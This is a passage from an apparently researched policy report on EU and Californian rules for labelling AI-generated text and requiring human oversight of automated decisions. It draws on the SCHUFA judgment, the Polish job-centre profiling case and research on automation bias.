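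The duty to label applies to text that AI has generated or altered and that the deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to include public administration, health, consumer safety and science. The duty covers, for example, a weather service's AI-written storm warning and investor information on a listed company's website, but not a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client, because nobody has published it. A report like Deloitte's could therefore reach a European ministry without a label, but might need one when the ministry put it online. The duty would probably also cover a security advisory on a software maker's public website, although the guidelines don't give that example.

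The code of practice is voluntary. It gives deployers a practical way to show that they comply, and the Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate for this purpose, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A label under the code must:

- show the letters "AI" as its main visual element;
- be clear to people without their having to click or use a special tool;
- appear no later than the reader's first exposure, for example near the headline.

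The Commission offers free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified". In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than icons without one. The tests covered noticeability, understanding, trust and perceived authenticity, but the code reports no test of whether the icons led anyone to check the content.

### The exception for reviewed text

AI-written text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval does not count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds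 editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

The main argument for the exception is that labels can make accurate text less effective. A civil protection official who has checked an AI-drafted flood warning wants people to believe and remember it, and both *The disclosure dilemma* and *Visible sources and invisible risks* suggest that a label would make that less likely. The exception also gives publishers a reason to pay for a review. As AI use becomes routine, labelling everything would no longer help readers tell texts apart, but naming the person responsible for each text would still be useful.

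The main argument against exempting reviewed AI text from labelling is that readers can't tell what a missing label means. A person may have written the text, an expert may have checked an AI draft, or the publisher may have broken the rule. Even a proper review misses some errors, which then appear in unlabelled text.

The exception is also hard to enforce. Under the code, established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must name who is responsible and describe their review staff and procedures, but they do not have to document the review of any individual text. An inspector could therefore confirm that a publisher has a fact-checking policy, but not whether anyone checked a particular article. A publisher that expects a label to deter readers has a reason to claim a review that barely happened, much as curl's reporters had a reason to leave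 the box unticked.

Records for every text would be a burden on small publishers, and in journalism they could expose confidential sources. But a short record for high-stakes material, such as health advice or security advisories, would take little time compared with the fact-checking that the guidelines already demand. With such records, the exception would be sound, because readers would lose a weak clue about the text's origin and gain a better one about its accuracy. Without them, it depends too heavily on trust. (Article 14 of the same law, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, is a separate requirement.)

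### A worked verification label

In this invented example, a company uses AI to draft an advisory about a flaw that lets an outsider crash its mail server, Larkmail. The advisory lists versions 4.2.0 to 4.2.6 as affected.

| Line of the label | Text | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI drafted this advisory. Ana Ruiz edited it. | Shows that the wording alone is no evidence of care |
| Identifier | The CVE entry exists and names Larkmail 4.2.0 to 4.2.6. | Rules out an invented or mismatched number |
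| Source code | Ruiz found the faulty function in the official 4.2.6 source. | Rules out a made-up function |
| Test | The proof of concept crashed 4.2.6 in three of three runs and did not crash 4.2.7. | Shows that the flaw is real and that the update stops this attack |
| Not checked | Nobody tested 4.2.0 to 4.2.5, or whether the flaw allows data theft. | Shows where the reader still has to rely on the draft |
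| Reviewer | Ana Ruiz, security engineer, with a contact address and a link to the test log | Gives the reader someone to ask and a record to inspect |
| Version | Applies to the text of 3 December 2026, 14:00. Any later change needs a new check. | Stops the label from vouching for words that nobody reviewed |

If a security advisory lists the versions on which the flaw was confirmed, an administrator running one of them, such as 4.2.6, can install the update knowing that the flaw is real. An administrator running 4.2.3 can see that nobody tested that version, and can either test it on a spare machine or simply update. The label "AI-generated" would not help either administrator decide what to do.

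A publisher will most want to leave out the "not checked" line. Without it, readers may assume that the check covered everything, especially if the label says only "human-verified". For a reference list, the line might read: "We confirmed that all 40 works exist and match their records. We read only the 12 that support the recommendations."

A verification label is also a self-declaration, so a careless or dishonest publisher can list checks that never took place, and an AI system can write the label in seconds. But it is easier to test than an origin label, because anyone can look up the CVE entry or repeat the Larkmail test, while there is usually no public record of whether an author used a chatbot. A client could check two or three lines at random before relying on the rest.

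The experiments support parts of this design indirectly. Wittenberg and colleagues found that wording matters, and the Commission's user tests favoured explicit text over a bare symbol. *Visible sources and invisible risks* proposes a notice about whether anyone has verified the information, but does not test one. None of these studies shows that a label like Ruiz's leads to better decisions.

A label listing completed checks could reduce further checking. In the online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and the label might have the same effect. That would save time if the completed checks were good, but would let errors through if they were not.

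An organisation could test the labels by giving some readers the verification label, others an origin label and the rest no label, with a few errors planted among the items. It should record how many readers open a source, how many act on a wrong item and how many reject a correct one. If the verification label raised the share who open a source from 20% to 30%, a test with about 290 readers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

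## Rules that require human review

Most laws that require an organisation to involve a person in a decision concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. They probably would not have applied to Deloitte's report or the SQLite advisories. The closest equivalents for cases like these are the court rules on citations and the CVE pilot for AI companies. But the laws on decisions about individuals define a proper review most fully, and they show how hard it is to require a good one.

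### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people assigned to this task be able to:

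- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

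The deployer, which uses the system, must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Public bodies and some private ones must also describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, which predates the law's amendment. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum review time per case and don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

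These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment was the first substantive change to the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

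One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until they publish one on oversight, each company has to work out for itself what "effectively" means.

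### When a human step counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

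The word "solely" suggests that the rule could easily be avoided by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan based on negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company about her data. It gave her the score but would not disclose how it had weighted the data, and it argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

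The court rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score can count as a "decision", that the calculation was automated, and that the score significantly affected her, because a German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If a score plays a "determining role" in lending, then producing it is an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by having an agency calculate the score and a bank formally make the decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, even though the bank could not.

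The judgment concerns the score and does not address how carefully a bank employee considered it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read it more broadly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that a decision can count as automated if the machine's output was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight articles and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

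This reading fits the court's concern about evasion but is difficult to apply. If a score is right 98% of the time, careful reviewers will also agree with it almost always. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a court would need to know what else they looked at.

The rule may also change. In its November 2025 package, the Commission proposed making automated decisions easier, which AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes as a move away from a general ban. An early draft from the member states seems to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that Parliament had not yet settled its own. So the current text remains in force.

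### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator adopted a more specific test in 2025. From January 2027, businesses that let technology replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or health care, will have to tell people and in many cases let them opt out. A business avoids these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

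An employee who sees only a score and an "approve" button would fail the second condition. But the test gives businesses a reason to exaggerate human involvement, because claiming it frees them from the notices and opt-outs. Publishers have a similar incentive under the AI Act's exception for reviewed text. A reviewer could also meet all three conditions and still miss most of the errors.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

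The AI Act mentions automation bias, and appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act misplaces the duty concerning this bias, because Article 14, the only article that mentions it, addresses providers. A provider can control the screen layout and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how readily people defer to a machine.

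Adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual may not be enough for a provider, since even a training course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the provider's duty wherever they control the causes of the bias, because it makes little sense to require "competence" and "training" but leave out the one bias that lawmakers named. That reading is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

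The duty could also make providers too cautious. A company afraid of a fine might fill its product with warnings that its output may be wrong, leading reviewers to reject correct results. Those mistakes would harm both the deployer and the people whose correct decisions were reversed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human errors to handing power to machines.

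Proving a breach is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they reject the defence that a provider only has to make awareness possible, not make sure that reviewers are actually aware. But the authorities then have to show that automation bias occurred, and one wrong approval rarely proves it, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine. Showing a pattern takes many decisions or an expensive experiment that recreates the review. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told and use time stamps to look for lapses of attention.

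An expert also needs to know what the right decision was. In a recruitment example used by Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider promises that its system will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten women and ten men, the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But a reviewer could still think the selection fair. Picking one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. If the reviewer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the system or used her own judgement. This is much less of a problem for questions that a record can settle, such as whether a court case exists.

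The Act lets providers judge whether a system on the high-risk list poses a significant risk. A provider may decide that its product is exempt because it only supports a human decision. Article 14's human oversight duty then doesn't apply, although people can defer to a supporting tool as easily as to any other.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the missing standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They consider testing each oversight arrangement the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive. Their fallback is a checklist approved by psychologists.

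### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments around the world rely on human oversight without asking whether people can provide it, and that the evidence suggests they can't. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency that could not defend a flawed system on its merits can adopt it by promising that an official will check every result. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

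The economics researcher Johannes Walter makes the same point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

The experiments on reviewers only partly support Green's premise. People do badly when they see a finished answer, have little time and have nothing to compare it with, as in many official decisions. They can do much better when they can look something up. His argument is therefore strongest against rules that require an official to judge a prediction, such as how likely someone is to find work, and weakest against rules that require checking a fact against an authoritative record.

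Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage quoted in The Observer's *Moral crumple zones*, Elish writes that the technology's reputation is protected "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

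The newspaper's examples include the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers, who had to monitor the car but seldom had to intervene.

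A reviewer who takes the blame for an error is a crumple zone if they had no realistic chance of finding it. An official with a minute per file and no access to the original documents fits that description. The lawyer in *Farris* does not, because he could have opened the cases he cited.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software calculated each person's profile from personal details and answers to a standard interview. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, were eligible for the fewest programmes. Staff could change the software's result, which was not meant to be final.

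Staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation in Berlin, later attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

A low override rate limits how good the review can have been, though it does not prove that the review was careless. Staff changed 0.58% of the profiles. Even if every change was justified, they could have caught 80% of the errors only if no more than about 0.73% of the profiles were wrong (0.58 divided by 0.8), which would be remarkable accuracy for predicting someone's job prospects from a short interview. If 10% were wrong, staff caught at most about 6% of the errors.

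Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the rules on profiling were partly unconstitutional because the government had used a ministerial regulation to set out which data the job centres could collect, and only an act of parliament could do that. The ruling left open whether a review that changes almost nothing counts as a review. Profiling ended in 2019, after five years in which the power to override had protected very few people.

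### What a person can add

*Better together*, a survey of the literature, identifies three reasons for wanting human oversight. A person may correct errors and bias, can be held accountable, unlike a machine, and can consider individual circumstances. The survey concludes that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

Green's criticism is aimed mainly at the first reason and does less to weaken the other two. A person may have information that the system lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw the patient's clinical history. A named official gives a rejected applicant someone to write to. But the official should also have enough time and authority to do the job, or Elish's objection applies.

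The right to contest a decision may be the most valuable part of these laws, because it reduces two of the main reasons why reviewers fail, rare errors and lack of evidence. In an invented example, a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. An official reviewing all the refusals would find an error in one of every 20. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal, and a tenth of the others, the office receives 120 appeals, of which 25, or about one in five, are justified. Claimants who appeal can also supply a missing payslip or point out a mistake.

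The other 25 wrongly refused people never appeal, perhaps because they find the process too difficult or don't know they can. A right to human review on request can't replace checking the system itself.

### Requiring a reviewer or requiring results

A law can require a reviewer to be present or require evidence that the review works. The table compares how each requirement might apply to the benefits office.

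| | A reviewer must be present | The office must show that review works |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a rule | A trained official approves every refusal | Officials catch at least 80% of wrong refusals in a twice-yearly test |
| Records about staff | Job descriptions and training certificates | The same, plus caseloads and time per case |
| Records about each case | Name, date and approval | Documents opened, the official's own finding and reasons for any change |
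| Records about errors | None | Detection and false positive rates, and audits of approved refusals |
| Cheapest way to cheat | Pay someone to click "approve" | Use test errors that are easy to spot |

The AI Act is closer to the first kind of rule, although the word "effectively" leaves room for the second. Some companies already expect very little proof of human oversight to be enough. When asked for it, they point to an organisational chart, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

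Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. In Poland, such a rule would have forced the government to test whether staff could recognise a wrong profile, and a poor result would have been a reason not to adopt the algorithm.

Requiring evidence also has drawbacks. A small organisation may handle too few cases to measure anything precisely, although several users of the same system could share a test. Some decisions have no agreed right answer, as the recruitment example shows, but the office can still test the factual part. For instance, it can enter a wrong income in a practice file and see whether the official checks it against the payslip. The stronger rule is therefore justified for decisions that depend on facts and can do serious harm. For decisions that are mostly a matter of judgement, a named reviewer and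 a good appeal process may be the most the law can usefully require.

### How an inspector could tell

If an inspector found a signature on every refusal at the benefits office, they would need other evidence to tell whether anyone had read the files.

1. **Compare the time stamps with the files.** An official who approved 400 refusals in a seven-hour day spent an average of 63 seconds on each. If the typical file has 15 pages, she can't have read them. A longer time proves less, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.
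2. **Check what the official opened.** If she looked at the claimant's documents in only 12 of the 400 cases, her decision in the others rested on the system's output.
3. **Redo a random sample.** Someone who has not seen the system's output decides 100 approved refusals again from the original documents. This shows how many errors got through.
4. **Follow some objections to the end.** The inspector finds out whether the official can reverse a result without permission, whether the reversal lasted and whether her manager complained about the delay.
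5. **Change the recommendation.** Officials receive closed cases as a test, with the system's recommendation set at random to "refuse" or "grant".

The last check comes closest to measuring the "determining role" in the SCHUFA judgment. If officials refuse 92% of the claims marked "refuse" and 15% of similar claims marked "grant", the recommendation alone changes the outcome in about 77% of cases. If they were deciding from the documents, the two rates would be close. Some difference is reasonable in borderline cases, where a careful official might give weight to a system that is usually right. The test must use closed cases so that it can't harm a real claimant.

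An inspector can do the first two checks only if the records exist. The AI Act requires keeping logs for only six months, so half of the year's logs may be gone by an annual inspection. The requirement also covers only the logs that the AI system generates automatically. If officials read the claimants' documents in a different program, those logs may not show whether anyone opened the documents.
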